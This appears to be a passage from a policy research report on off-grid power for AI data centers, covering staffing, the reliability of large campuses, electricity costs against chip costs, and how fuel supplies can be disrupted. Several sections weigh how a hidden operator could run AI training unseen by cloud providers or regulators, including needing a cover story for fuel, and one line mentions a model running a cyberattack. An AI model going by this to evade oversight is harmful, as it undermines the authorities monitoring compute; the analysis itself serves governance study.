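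None of these sources says how many staff are needed to operate the plant, so we estimated it. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five people, because each works about 1,800 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The reference site doesn't strictly need constant staffing, since alarms can alert a mechanic who lives nearby. Two or three people with the right skills could share the work. The table gives similar estimates for larger sites, assuming 1 MW engines at the two smaller sites and 4.25 MW engines at the largest.

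| Site | Engines running | Minor services per year | People to run the power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 1 | 4 or 5 | 2–3 on call, or about 5 for constant watch |
| 10 MW | 10 | 44 | 6–10 |
| 100 MW | 24 | 105 | 20–30 |

These numbers don't include fuel deliveries, guards, the people who look after the computers, or the visiting specialists who would do most of the overhauls. In 2021, Crusoe's flare-gas business had about two field staff for every three systems, and it could send the same mechanic to several wells in a week. A hidden site that kept its own crew would need more people per megawatt. If it called a dealer for repairs instead, it would have to let an outsider in.

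### How well have the large AI campuses worked?

The largest experiments with isolated power for AI are American data center campuses that built their own power plants because the grid couldn't supply them quickly enough. Some have since connected to the grid, and others are still under construction, so the record of isolated operation is short.

Colossus 1 has been running since July 2024, at first without a grid connection. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* listed it as operational in June 2026, with 340 MW of power for computers and the equivalent of 276,000 H100s. The AI company Anthropic has agreed to use all of its capacity. xAI, now part of SpaceX, evidently kept the hardware running well enough to find a customer, but it hasn't published how often the isolated plant failed.

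Colossus 2, also in Memphis, opened in January 2026 and ran mainly on its own turbines for about ten months. Its power plant is just across the state line in Mississippi, and Occam Edge obtained the records of that state's regulators. In mid-2026 the plant had sixty rented turbines on trailers, with a total capacity of 1,445 MW. They included six models from three manufacturers, which makes it harder to keep spare parts and train mechanics. The permanent plant will have 41 turbines and about 1,200 MW. Nobody outside the company knows the site's actual load, so outsiders can't calculate the reserve of either fleet.

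The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, has since connected Colossus 2 to its grid, Skidmore (2026) reported in December in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*. Musk says the connection will add almost 1,000 MW, though the utility hasn't confirmed that figure. SpaceX is also removing its temporary turbines. It plans to install 3,300 MWh of batteries, according to *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Epoch AI projects that the computers will eventually need about 1,500 MW. The batteries could supply that for around two hours, which is plenty of time to start spare turbines but far too little to cover a long failure.

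Crusoe built a 360 MW gas plant with ten turbines in Abilene, Texas, for a campus it developed for OpenAI and Oracle. According to Occam Edge, Crusoe originally registered twelve turbines, then cut the number to ten and raised the expected running time of half of them from 5,880 to 8,760 hours a year. If the new figure is literal, all ten turbines run every hour of the year and none is a spare. But it may only be the maximum that Crusoe wanted its permit to allow. Abilene was also due to have a grid connection, which reduces the need for spare turbines.

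The campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will be a better test of a large isolated plant. The developer Vantage is building it for OpenAI, and the power company VoltaGrid is supplying the engines. Pandey and colleagues describe 1,400 MW of computing and 2,300 MW of generation, which is 64 percent more. Most of the difference is for cooling on the hottest days, and only 10 to 17 percent is for engine failures and maintenance.

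Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to start operating soon after September 2026. It was still under construction on October 18, and in November Texas issued a new permit for 620 engines totaling 2,582 MW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The previous permit covered 709 MW. If all 620 engines ran constantly, mechanics would have to do about 50 minor services a week.

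In July 2026, the gas turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia went down for 24 hours and the site switched to backup diesel generators, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*. Neighbors complained about the generators' fumes and noise. *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* (Williams, 2026) describes a man who left his home, apparently because of the same event. The report doesn't mention any loss of computing. The outage shows why one type of generator may not be enough and that a second type can cover for it.

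Axios also mentions reports that the Abilene campus went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. These outages are hard to interpret without knowing how many buildings stopped or whether the turbines were at fault, since a grid connection wouldn't have helped with a broken cooling system.

### The dispute over reliability

SemiAnalysis, which published the work by Pandey, Holbrook and their colleagues, sells energy research to companies in the industry. Holbrook and colleagues reject the description of these plants as "science experiments", citing 3,000 MW of American computing that they expect to run behind the meter by the end of 2026. Elsewhere in the same article, they describe that amount as already running.

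Occam Edge is more doubtful. It tracks twelve projects, with about 10,600 MW of announced capacity, that rely mainly on their own generation. In public documents, it found no complete evidence that any of the sites could keep its computers running if its largest generator failed at peak load. Its founder, Christian Okoye, told Axios that power engineers are worried the sites will miss their reliability targets. The energy investor Jigar Shah called off-grid power "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and predicts that much of the planned capacity will never be built.

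Neither side has shown how often the power fails. Holbrook and colleagues count megawatts in operation, which would include a campus that stops several times a month. Occam Edge has found missing paperwork, which is weaker evidence than a record of breakdowns. It acknowledges that owners and lenders may have the test results in private, and that most of the projects haven't started running. It also reasonably argues that the lack of reported outages means little because operators seldom publish them.

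The two sides disagree less about the engineering than about how much reliability customers need. Holbrook and colleagues say that some projects plan for 99 to 99.9 percent availability while isolated, or 9 to 88 hours of outages a year, and expect a later grid connection to cut outages tenfold. For a company that has promised its customers uninterrupted service, 88 hours would be a serious failure. Vendors promise more. In Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries*, an executive at the pipeline company Williams claims 99.999 percent for turbines with batteries, or five minutes of outages a year. That would be far better than the public grid, and the claim needs an operating record to support it.

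Remote mines provide better evidence for small sites. Occam Edge itself cites the Agnew gold mine in Australia, whose isolated plant gets half its energy from renewable sources and has a reported reliability of 99.99 percent, or under an hour of outages a year. However, that plant has several types of generation and didn't have to be ready in a few months. AI chips also switch on and off in unison, unlike mining machinery, but the batteries at Colossus 1 show that an operator can handle the resulting swings in demand. An isolated plant of a few megawatts can therefore be very reliable if its owner pays for spares and tests it properly. It is still uncertain whether a gigawatt plant built in a hurry can be as reliable.

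### How much reliability would a hidden site need?

A hidden training site has no customers to serve, so it can tolerate outages that a cloud company could not. Large training runs stop often anyway. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, almost all from faulty hardware or software. Automatic restarts kept the effective training time above 90 percent. At the same failure rate per chip, a site with 1,000 similar chips would have an interruption about every two days. A weekly power failure would add only modestly to the number of interruptions.

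Each sudden failure wastes the work done since the last checkpoint, the saved copy from which training resumes. If the program saves every hour, it loses half an hour of work on average, and restarting may take another half hour. One failure a week therefore wastes 0.6 percent of the running time, plus the outage itself.

A battery could prevent most of the lost work by keeping the computers on while the program saves a checkpoint. A run of 10²⁴ operations suits a model of about 90 billion parameters. Its checkpoint would take up around 1.3 terabytes, since training has to save several numbers for each parameter. At 10 gigabytes a second, saving it would take just over two minutes, during which the site would use less than 40 kWh.

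Even a single engine would be good enough if its failures were short, since 95 percent availability adds only a day or two to a 29-day run. A long breakdown is the larger danger. If the crankshaft broke and a replacement took three weeks to arrive, the same run would take 50 days. A second engine removes most of that risk for about 2 percent of the cost of the data center and its servers. A hidden operator has another reason to buy one, since an urgent repair may mean bringing in a stranger.

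Unstable power could do more damage than an outage, because voltage that rises too high or repeatedly drops out can destroy the power supplies in servers that the operator may be unable to replace. A battery system between the generators and the computers protects against this, and it is probably the last thing an operator should leave out to save money.

Running a finished model can require more reliability than training one, depending on the task. A model searching software for security flaws can stop for a day and continue where it left off, but one controlling a cyberattack in progress might lose its access during an outage of a few minutes. An operator who needed continuous operation could pay for N+1+1 at one site, or run copies of the model at two sites with cheaper power plants, so that one could take over when the other failed.

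## What does off-grid electricity cost, and does the cost matter beside the price of the chips?

Spare engines, batteries and mechanics keep an isolated site running but add to the cost of its electricity. That added cost matters less for AI computing than for bitcoin mining. At recent prices, a bitcoin miner earns around $100 per megawatt-hour, while AI chips using the same amount of electricity rent for almost $1,800.

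### A megawatt-hour from diesel

To compare the options fairly, we give them all the same financial terms. As in the first section's example, the plant lasts ten years and the discount rate is 8 percent. Prices stay constant, and the equipment is worth nothing at the end. The other assumptions for the reference site are:

- An engine-powered site has 2 MW of engines for its 1 MW load. Diesel sets cost $800 per kW, Vernon's figure. Gas engines cost $1,800, within the range of $1,700 to $2,000 that Pandey and colleagues give for larger models, including installation.
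- A battery of about 1 MWh smooths the load and costs $500,000.
- Two mechanics on call cost $100,000 each per year, and parts cost another $100,000. These are our own estimates.

Diesel was expensive in late 2026. The average American pump price was $5.695 a gallon on November 24, according to FleetOwner's *Diesel and gasoline prices decline ahead of Thanksgiving travel*, or $1.50 a litre. At a discount rate of 8 percent, ten yearly payments of $1 are worth $6.71 today, so the costs over the plant's life are:

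Construction: 2,000 kW × $800 + $500,000 = $2.1 million

Maintenance and staff: $300,000 × 6.71 = $2.0 million

Fuel: 8,760 MWh × 270 litres × $1.50 × 6.71 = $23.8 million

Electricity: 8,760 MWh × 6.71 = 58,800 MWh

LCOE: $27.9 million ÷ 58,800 MWh = $475 per MWh

Fuel makes up 85 percent of that cost. The spare megawatt of generators adds $14 per MWh, so leaving it out would save very little.

### How the other supplies compare

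We price pipeline gas at $7.70 per million Btu, the eastern Colorado price in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). We assume trucked gas costs $15, including compression, trailers and drivers. For flare gas, we assume a token $0.50, plus $450,000 for a treatment unit and an extra $100,000 a year for servicing and moving.

The solar site has 6 MW of panels and 17 MWh of batteries, which in Las Vegas would meet 97 percent of its load. Upkeep costs $150,000 a year. The table uses two sets of equipment prices because they vary so widely. The American prices, from *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026), are $1.432 million per MW of panels and $477,000 per MWh of batteries. The low prices are $600,000 per MW, from Vernon's estimate for panels without grid equipment, and $122,000 per MWh, from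 the Saudi battery auctions. A 1 MW backup diesel generator adds $800,000 to the construction cost and $25,000 a year to the upkeep.

| Supply | Cost to build | Construction, per MWh | Maintenance and staff, per MWh | Fuel, per MWh | Total per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | $2.1 million | $36 | $34 | $405 | $475 |
| Flare gas | $4.55 million | $77 | $46 | $5 | $128 |
| Pipeline gas | $4.1 million | $70 | $34 | $73 | $177 |
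| Trucked gas | $4.1 million | $70 | $34 | $143 | $247 |
| Solar and batteries, American prices | $16.7 million | $293 | $18 | None | $311 |
| The same with a diesel reserve | $17.5 million | $298 | $20 | $12 | $330 |
| Solar and batteries, low prices | $5.7 million | $100 | $18 | None | $118 |
| The same with a diesel reserve | $6.5 million | $111 | $20 | $12 | $143 |
| American industrial grid power, 2025 | | | | | $86 |

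The grid price is the national average that Rabobank's *The marathon* (2026) uses. All of the off-grid supplies cost more.

Electricity from almost free gas costs $128 per MWh, because the owner still has to pay for engines and mechanics. Solar is even cheaper, but only in a place as sunny as Las Vegas and for an owner who can buy the equipment at low prices.

The ranking also depends on how long the site operates. Over 25 years, with one battery replacement, solar at American prices would cost about $235 per MWh. Over five years it would cost $510, about the same as diesel at $500. For a project of a few months, diesel is much cheaper than a new solar plant, since the owner can rent the generators and buy only the fuel needed.

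Larger gas plants are usually cheaper than our 1 MW example. Rabobank estimates that power from gas engines costs $107 per MWh after five years, with gas at $3.50 per million Btu. At the same gas price, power at our site would cost $137, largely because the site has a spare for every engine and needs its own mechanics. In the bank's model, the cost of engine power falls to between $80 and $90 by year nine, then rises back to around $100 in year ten, when the owner has to rebuild the engines. Another Rabobank analysis, *The sprint*, gives a range of $100 to $165 for all behind-the-meter power, against $90 to $95 for grid alternatives.

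Newkirk and colleagues estimate higher costs for gas. In their model, electricity from a 10 to 20 MW plant costs $250 to $300 per MWh, and the cost drops sharply as plants get larger. But they consider only turbines, which suit small sites poorly, and not the reciprocating engines that a small site would be more likely to use.

Their solar estimates are close to ours. At a large site in West Texas, built to run 99 percent of the time, solar power costs $330 per MWh with conventional wiring and $270 with direct current throughout. The cost depends more on the weather than on total sunshine. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive about the same sunlight over a year, but solar power costs $210 per MWh at the first and $610 at the second, which has much worse cloudy spells.

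### Diesel at a remote site

Fuel prices can change the cost of diesel power by hundreds of dollars per MWh. American diesel averaged around $3.70 a gallon in 2025 and reached a record $6.529 in September 2026, according to Land Line's *Diesel dip?*. *US diesel prices fall below $6 a gallon on easing tensions* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the high prices to Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries and the American and Israeli war against Iran, and reports that prices in California briefly passed $10. Some Alaskan villages that receive fuel by plane have paid more than $10 a gallon.

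| Diesel price | Per litre | Fuel, per MWh | LCOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| American average, 2025 | $0.98 | $264 | $334 |
| American government forecast for 2027 | $1.33 | $359 | $429 |
| American average, November 24, 2026 | $1.50 | $405 | $475 |
| American record, September 2026 | $1.72 | $466 | $536 |
| $10 a gallon | $2.64 | $713 | $783 |

The American averages are pump prices, which include road taxes of around 60 cents a gallon. Generator fuel is usually exempt, which would save about $40 per MWh.

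Fuel can cost far more in war zones. In 2009, American officials said that a gallon could cost as much as $400 by the time it reached remote outposts in Afghanistan. At that price, the reference site would pay more than $28,000 per MWh, and no AI operator would choose diesel. But this extreme figure included military transport and protection, sometimes with helicopters. A site that ordinary tankers can reach would pay much closer to the market price.

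### Why the grid is usually cheaper

In *Beyond the Grid*, Curcio (2026) compares nine on-site technologies for AI data centers with grid power and concludes that "nothing beats the wire". He calculates the cost of all the energy a complete site uses, including the standby charges it pays a utility to keep capacity ready. Most comparisons instead use the cost of electricity as it leaves the power plant, but Curcio argues that no data center can buy power at that price. He also lets the grid price respond to growth in data center demand, while other studies hold it fixed.

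The cheapest plant in his comparison is a combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. It produces electricity at $47 per MWh, but the cost for the complete site is about $114. Standby charges account for part of the extra $67, and most of the rest is probably the cost of covering the hours when the plant is down. Grid electricity costs $92 per MWh.

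A hidden site would pay no standby charges, because no utility would know about it, but it would have to provide its own backup power. In our pipeline gas example, the spare engines and the battery cost $39 per MWh, more than a fifth of the total. Pandey and colleagues also name spare capacity as the main reason on-site gas power costs more than grid power.

The other technologies do worse. Curcio finds that four-hour batteries can supply no more than about 18 percent of a site's energy over a year, which is consistent with four hours being a sixth of a day. Hydrogen would cost about 1.9 times as much as grid power even after the world had spent $1 trillion on the equipment to make it.

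Some studies do find that on-site power is cheaper than grid power. In *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (2026), a combined-cycle plant cuts a Texas data center's yearly cost by 27 percent, from $75.9 million to $55.6 million. That result uses 2023 prices, when gas cost only $2.63 per million Btu and grid electricity in Texas was expensive. Rabobank expects the cost of combined-cycle power to fall from $101 per MWh after five years to $55 after fifteen, well below the grid price it uses. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) finds that a combined-cycle plant also outperforms solar with batteries.

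So Curcio's conclusion probably doesn't hold for large plants with cheap gas and many years to recover their cost. These exceptions have little relevance to a 1 MW site, which is far too small for a combined-cycle plant.

### Electricity beside the chips

Vernon estimates that the reference site and its servers would cost $40 million, or $8 million a year if written off evenly over five years. The table compares this with the yearly cost of power. The figures are based on an assumed 650 H100s, the low end of the range in the first section, so each chip-hour takes about 1.5 kWh.

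| Electricity price per MWh | Power per year | Compared with depreciation | Power per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.53 million | 7% | $0.09 |
| $86 (grid) | $0.75 million | 9% | $0.13 |
| $110 | $0.96 million | 12% | $0.17 |
| $300 | $2.63 million | 33% | $0.46 |
| $475 (diesel) | $4.16 million | 52% | $0.73 |

On the grid, the site costs $8.75 million a year. With diesel at $1 a litre, close to the 2025 price, electricity has an LCOE of $340 per MWh and the site costs $11 million a year, about a quarter more. At the November 2026 price, the increase is 39 percent. An operator who could afford the chips could probably afford the diesel.

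Rental prices support this. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a similar $2.82. Some providers charge far more, such as Nebius, a cloud company that raised its on-demand price to $4.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Diesel power at $0.73 an hour is 27 percent of the lowest of these prices and 16 percent of the highest.

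Diesel power costs a smaller share of the rent for newer chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rent of a B200, which is one generation newer than the H100, at $9.52 an hour in late November. The chip uses roughly 2.5 kW with cooling, so running it on diesel would cost about $1.20 an hour, or 13 percent of the rent.

Electricity would also cost little compared with the revenue from large computing contracts. The data center company IREN has a deal with Microsoft worth $9.7 million a year per megawatt of computers, and Nebius has reported $20 to $25 million for some of its contracts, according to Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026). Modo Energy calculates that gas-engine power at $125 per MWh would take about 13 percent of IREN's revenue and 5 to 6 percent of Nebius's.

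Holbrook and colleagues go much further and claim that a company selling answers from its own leading models can earn $100 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the reference site would earn back a year's diesel bill in about two weeks. Few companies have models that anyone would pay so much for, and a hidden operator may earn nothing. For that operator, comparing the cost of power with the cost of the hardware is more useful than comparing it with revenue.

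### The same test for a bitcoin miner

Bitcoin machines compete by making guesses, called hashes, and the network pays them roughly in proportion to how many they make. On July 20, 2026, a miner earned about $30.60 a day for every quadrillion hashes a second, according to VanEck's *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026). An efficient current machine uses 15 joules per trillion hashes, so that much computing draws 15 kW, or 0.36 MWh a day. The highest electricity price at which the machine can break even is therefore:

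$30.60 ÷ 0.36 MWh = $85 per MWh

That break-even price is just under the average American industrial price for electricity, and a miner paying it would have nothing left for the machine. Bitcoin was worth about $63,700 at the time and around $78,000 in September. If competition among miners stayed the same, the increase would have raised the break-even price to about $104.

Older machines need even cheaper power. VanEck's *Mid-December 2025 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2025) puts the break-even power price for the S19 XP, a model from 2022, at about $120 per MWh in December 2024 and $77 a year later. At the July 2026 rate it would be about $59. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Dips as Difficulty Tops 100 Trillion for First Time* (2024) reported that an older model, the S19 Pro, earned slightly less than $60 per MWh in November 2024. In July 2026 it would have earned about $43.

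Mining bitcoin on diesel power would lose money at any of these rates. With efficient machines at July's rate, the reference site would earn about $745,000 a year and spend $3.5 million on fuel. Even if diesel cost only $0.40 a litre, the fuel alone would cost $108 per MWh.

Flare gas at $128 per MWh is also too expensive for a bitcoin miner, but a miner doesn't need the spare engine, battery or treatment unit in our example. Without them, and with mechanics who also look after other wells, the cost could fall to about $50 per MWh. This helps explain why bitcoin mining suited Crusoe's oil-field containers.

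New bitcoin machines cost roughly $1 million per megawatt, compared with $40 million for an AI site. A bitcoin miner on the grid therefore spends more on electricity each year than its machines lose in value, while an AI operator spends about a tenth of what its machines lose.

### When would power become a large part of the cost?

The result depends heavily on hardware prices. If the reference site cost $21 million instead of $40 million, its yearly depreciation would equal its diesel power bill. If the owner filled a cheap building with used chips for $10 million, depreciation would be $2 million a year, and switching from the grid to diesel would more than double the total cost.

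In 2026, however, used chips were not especially cheap. H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January, and even the A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Chips from the last few years seem to be holding their value better than older ones. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) finds that the median advertised rent for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour in two years, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

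Old chips also use more energy for the same work. An A100 takes about twice as much electricity as an H100 for a given amount of 16-bit computing. Diesel power for a training run of 10²⁴ operations would cost around $500,000 with H100s and $1 million with A100s. A government limited to inefficient chips by export controls would also pay more for power.

Low utilization instead reduces electricity's share of the total cost. If the chips worked only half the time and used a fifth of their normal power while idle, the diesel site's electricity would cost $2.7 million a year instead of $4.2 million, while depreciation would still be $8 million. Each useful hour of computing would cost much more, but electricity would fall from 34 to 26 percent of the total.

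Theft and protection add to the cost of fuel. To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose that thieves take a fifth of every delivery and that bribes and armed escorts cost $10,000 per tanker. The owner would need 99 tankers a year instead of 79 to receive enough fuel. Electricity would cost about $690 per MWh, or $6 million a year, and the site's total cost would be 60 percent higher than on the grid. The hardware would still cost more than the power.

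### When are renting and grid power still better?

For a short project, renting chips is far cheaper than buying them. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 690,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.9 million at $2.74 an hour. The reference site would cost $40 million up front. The owner could resell the chips afterwards, but would have to find a buyer, and prices might have fallen.

The gap is narrower for a site that runs constantly for five years. With interest at 8 percent, the hardware costs $10 million a year, or $1.76 per chip-hour. Diesel raises the total to $2.49, only slightly less than the rent, and renting becomes cheaper if the chips are busy less than about 90 percent of the time. With grid power, owning costs $1.89 at full use and stays cheaper than renting until use falls to just under 70 percent. These figures leave out the staff who look after the computers, so the real thresholds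 are higher.

An operator who needs secrecy may be unable to rent chips, because a cloud provider knows who pays and can see how many chips a customer uses. The next cheapest choice is to own the chips and run them on grid power, if the operator can get that power without attracting attention. Grid power costs the reference site $3.4 million a year less than diesel. Over five years that saves $17 million, enough to buy 40 percent more hardware. Pipeline gas costs only $800,000 a year more than grid power.

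Ordinary companies have another reason to pay for off-grid power, since a grid connection can take years. Newkirk and colleagues add the value of this lost time to the cost of electricity:

Adjusted LCOE = (Σ (Cₜ + Vₜ) / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)) ÷ (Σ Eₜ / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5))

Here Cₜ is the cost of building and running the power system in year t, and Vₜ is the rent the chips could have earned while waiting for power. If an H100-hour is valued at $2.40, each month of delay costs the reference site $1.1 million, as much as four months of paying for diesel instead of grid power.

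They assume that a solar plant takes two years to build, a gas turbine plant about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the state. With these times, solar with direct-current wiring is the cheapest option in 85 percent of American locations, and the grid is cheapest in the rest. If gas plants took only three years, solar's share would drop to about 55 percent.

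This method probably overstates the cost of waiting. It counts the full rent of the chips as lost, but a company that knew its connection was three years away could order the chips later or run them somewhere else in the meantime. The company would then lose only the profit from starting sooner.

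## How easily can the power supply of an off-grid site be cut?

An AI operator can afford expensive fuel but still needs someone able and willing to deliver it. Wars, frozen gas wells and disputes with suppliers can all stop the power at a site even when nobody is targeting it. Cutting the power deliberately is harder, because the attacker has to know that the site exists.

### When the tankers stop coming

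Mali is landlocked and brings in 95 percent of its fuel by road. On September 3, 2025, JNIM, a jihadist group affiliated with al-Qaeda, declared a fuel blockade of the capital, Bamako. It threatened any haulier that carried fuel to the city, and the number of commercial convoys fell drastically, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Mali : la DGCC annonce 830 camions-citernes reçus à Bamako* (2026). allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), an analysis by Hassane Sissoko, cites counts of at least 130 tankers destroyed in the first few months and more than 300 over the whole blockade.

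The shortages came and went. Africanews' *Deadly Jihadist attack hits fuel convoy in Western Mali* (2026) reports that supplies were improving in January 2026 when attackers burned dozens of tankers near the western city of Kayes and killed at least 15 people. Diesel ran short again in March. An Institute for Security Studies analysis on allAfrica (2026) reports that JNIM and Tuareg separatists attacked several cities and killed the defense minister in late April, and that JNIM blocked the roads west of Bamako five days later.

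By then the army was escorting tankers in large convoys, with help from Turkish drones and Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary force. *Militants threaten blockade of Mali capital raising fuel supply fears* (Sankare, 2026) reports that more than 830 tankers had reached the capital by early May. Another 957 arrived on October 10, and *Mali : afflux massif de près de 5 400 camions-citernes* (Kossonou) gives a two-month total of nearly 5,400.

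That is about 90 tankers a day. At this rate, the 300 tankers that the jihadists destroyed equal less than four days of deliveries, yet Bamako had shortages for months. Most of the missing fuel was probably in trucks whose owners wouldn't risk the trip.

If Malian tankers hold about 30,000 litres each, a 1 MW site near Bamako would need one in 400 of them, a 10 MW site one in 40, and a 100 MW site almost one in four. The Malian army, which was already struggling to supply the capital, would have to protect the extra traffic.

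A remote site would fare worse than one near the capital. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report from September, describes Bamako with fuel at most stations and power nearly all day, after cuts that had lasted about 15 hours. Mopti still had only five hours of power a day. In Bandiagara people could find fuel only on the black market, and Koro and Bankass had been almost continuously dark for months. Sissoko cites analysts who warned in 2025 that an army can escort convoys on only a few roads at a time.

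Rationing also puts private generator owners at a disadvantage. In March 2026, Mali's scarce diesel went mainly to the state power company while gravel trucks stood idle, according to *Mali : Blocus jihadiste, Bamako confrontée à une pénurie de gazole*, an article relaying AFP on the partisan site Sahel Intelligence. A grid customer might have had a few hours of electricity on a day when a generator owner could buy no fuel. A government site would have done better, because the authorities prioritized military and government needs at the worst times.

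### Convoys, air strikes and embargoes

Armed escorts are expensive and put people at risk. In 2009, the US Army Environmental Policy Institute estimated that one person was killed or wounded for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan in 2007, and for every 39 in Iraq. At the Afghan rate and with 20 tankers per convoy, a 100 MW site would need almost 400 convoys a year, with about 16 expected casualties. A 10 MW site would need 40 convoys a year, with one or two casualties. A 1 MW site would need only four, with one casualty every six years on average, but it would have to store three months of fuel.

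Aircraft can destroy tanker trucks much faster than ambushes can. In October 2015, the American-led coalition began bombing the oil trade of Islamic State, which then held much of eastern Syria. On November 16, its aircraft destroyed 116 trucks near the town of Abu Kamal after dropping leaflets that told the drivers to run. About a week later, they destroyed 283 more.

If a round trip to the fuel depot takes four days, a 100 MW site needs 88 tankers on the road, a 10 MW site needs nine, and a 1 MW site needs one. The strike near Abu Kamal could have destroyed the 100 MW site's whole fleet. But Islamic State's oil trade survived. The following spring, American officials estimated that its production had fallen by about 30 percent. A 1 MW site, which needs one tanker load every four or five days, could probably still have bought enough fuel.

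An embargo on a whole country also hurts large sites most. Since the end of 2017, the United Nations has limited North Korea to 500,000 barrels of refined oil products a year, or about 80 million litres. A 100 MW diesel site would burn three times that much, a 10 MW site 30 percent of it, and a 1 MW site 3 percent. United Nations experts have repeatedly concluded that North Korea exceeds the limit, partly by moving fuel between ships at sea. Even so, the government would have to divert fuel from its army or farms to run a 100 MW site.

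### The diesel shock of 2026

The war with Iran disrupted diesel supplies in countries far from the fighting. In April 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz closed, the world was missing about 13 percent of its oil supply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Strait of Hormuz closure forces a choice*. Crude oil shipments later recovered, but missile strikes had damaged refineries around the Gulf, so diesel stayed scarce. Fakti.bg's *Which war has a bigger impact on diesel prices*, which relays BBC reporting, says five Gulf states exported about 670,000 barrels of refined fuel a day in September 2026, less than half their 2025 rate.

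Export bans and rationing can shut down a site even if its owner could easily pay higher fuel prices. *The World On Edge, Fuel Rationing Beginning*, an alarmed piece in the industry newsletter Energy News Beat, reported in April that China, South Korea and Thailand had banned fuel exports, Vietnam was rationing, and Australia had only 30 days of diesel in stock. A hospital or farm can ask the authorities for an allocation, but the owner of a secret data center would need a convincing cover story to do so.

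The shock also shows that a shortage can far outlast a tank holding a month's fuel. Analysts cited in Mint's *Oil is flowing from Hormuz again* expected no full recovery until well into 2027. American pump prices were already falling fast by mid-November, according to *Today's Big Energy Stories* (Blackmon, 2026), but the United States has its own refineries.

### Gas and solar

A site that runs on gas has much less warning of a cutoff than one that runs on diesel. A site at an oil well usually stores no gas, so its engines stop within minutes once the flow is cut. A 1 MWh battery would run the reference site for one more hour, long enough to save the training run.

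An owner's decision to shut down a well may be harder to predict than the well's natural decline. When the oil price collapsed in 2020, companies in North Dakota shut down wells that had become unprofitable, and the state's oil output fell from about 1.4 million barrels a day in March to under 0.9 million in May. The associated gas stopped with the oil. A computing site at one of those wells would have had to move or wait for months, however much the site's owner offered to pay for the gas.

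A pipeline draws on many wells, but it can also fail. In February 2021 a freeze cut gas production in Texas by almost half within days, and most of the lost production took about a week to return. Holbrook and colleagues explain that a pipeline company can curtail interruptible service whenever capacity is tight, while a firm contract entitles the buyer to a maximum daily quantity. They recommend that a large plant have a way to keep running if its gas line fails, such as another independent line, stored liquefied gas or engines that can burn two fuels. A 100 MW site could justify that expense, but at 1 MW a diesel generator and a tank would be simpler.

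A solar site doesn't depend on a fuel supplier, so cutting its power requires damaging the equipment. Panels are easy to damage because they have to lie in the open. In June 2023, a hailstorm in Scottsbluff, Nebraska, shattered most of the panels of a 5.2 MW solar farm, nearly as large as the reference site's 6 MW array. If only a third of the panels broke, the rest would still run the computers for much of the day.

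Inverters are a weaker point, because a few cabinets carry all of the site's power. A manufacturer may also be able to switch them off remotely, but only if they are connected to the internet. In November 2024, some American owners of inverters from the Chinese company Deye reportedly found them disabled, with a message that the model was not allowed in the United States.

The table compares the supplies. The times are our own estimates for the reference site, with no second source of power.

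| Supply | What could stop it | When the computers go dark | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | Blocked roads, rationing, a seller who refuses | When the tank is empty, often after a week to a month | Hours after a tanker arrives, but a blockade can last months |
| Flare gas | The owner closes the well, sells the gas elsewhere or ends the deal | Within minutes, or an hour with a 1 MWh battery | Days if the well restarts, weeks to move to another |
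| Pipeline gas | Freezing weather, a closed valve, a curtailed contract | Minutes to a few hours | Days to weeks |
| Trucked gas | Blocked roads, a broken compressor at the source | One or two days for each full trailer on site | Hours after a trailer arrives |
| Solar and batteries | Hail, sabotage, disabled inverters | At once if all inverters fail, and within a day if the panels do | Weeks with local spares, months without imports |

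A tank of diesel gives the operator the longest warning, and solar depends least on outside supplies. Power would be hardest to cut at a site with both, because a full tank could last about a year in a sunny place.

### Can suppliers be stopped from selling the equipment?

Large gas turbines are scarce. Holbrook and colleagues count firm orders for 75,000 MW of behind-the-meter generation for AI, and they put the first open delivery slots for turbines after 2030. Some buyers resell their places in the queue. In one such deal, the new buyer paid 16 percent more than the factory price, or 46 percent more with all costs included.

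Latitude Media reports that the investment bank Jefferies was less worried in February 2026, when it said generators were "increasingly not the primary bottleneck". Large turbines were more than 90 percent booked for 2028, but the smaller machines that suit on-site power were about 65 percent booked for 2028 and 33 percent for 2029. The bank also expected a market in used generators as campuses connect to the grid. According to both accounts, transformers, switchgear and skilled workers are likely to run short next.

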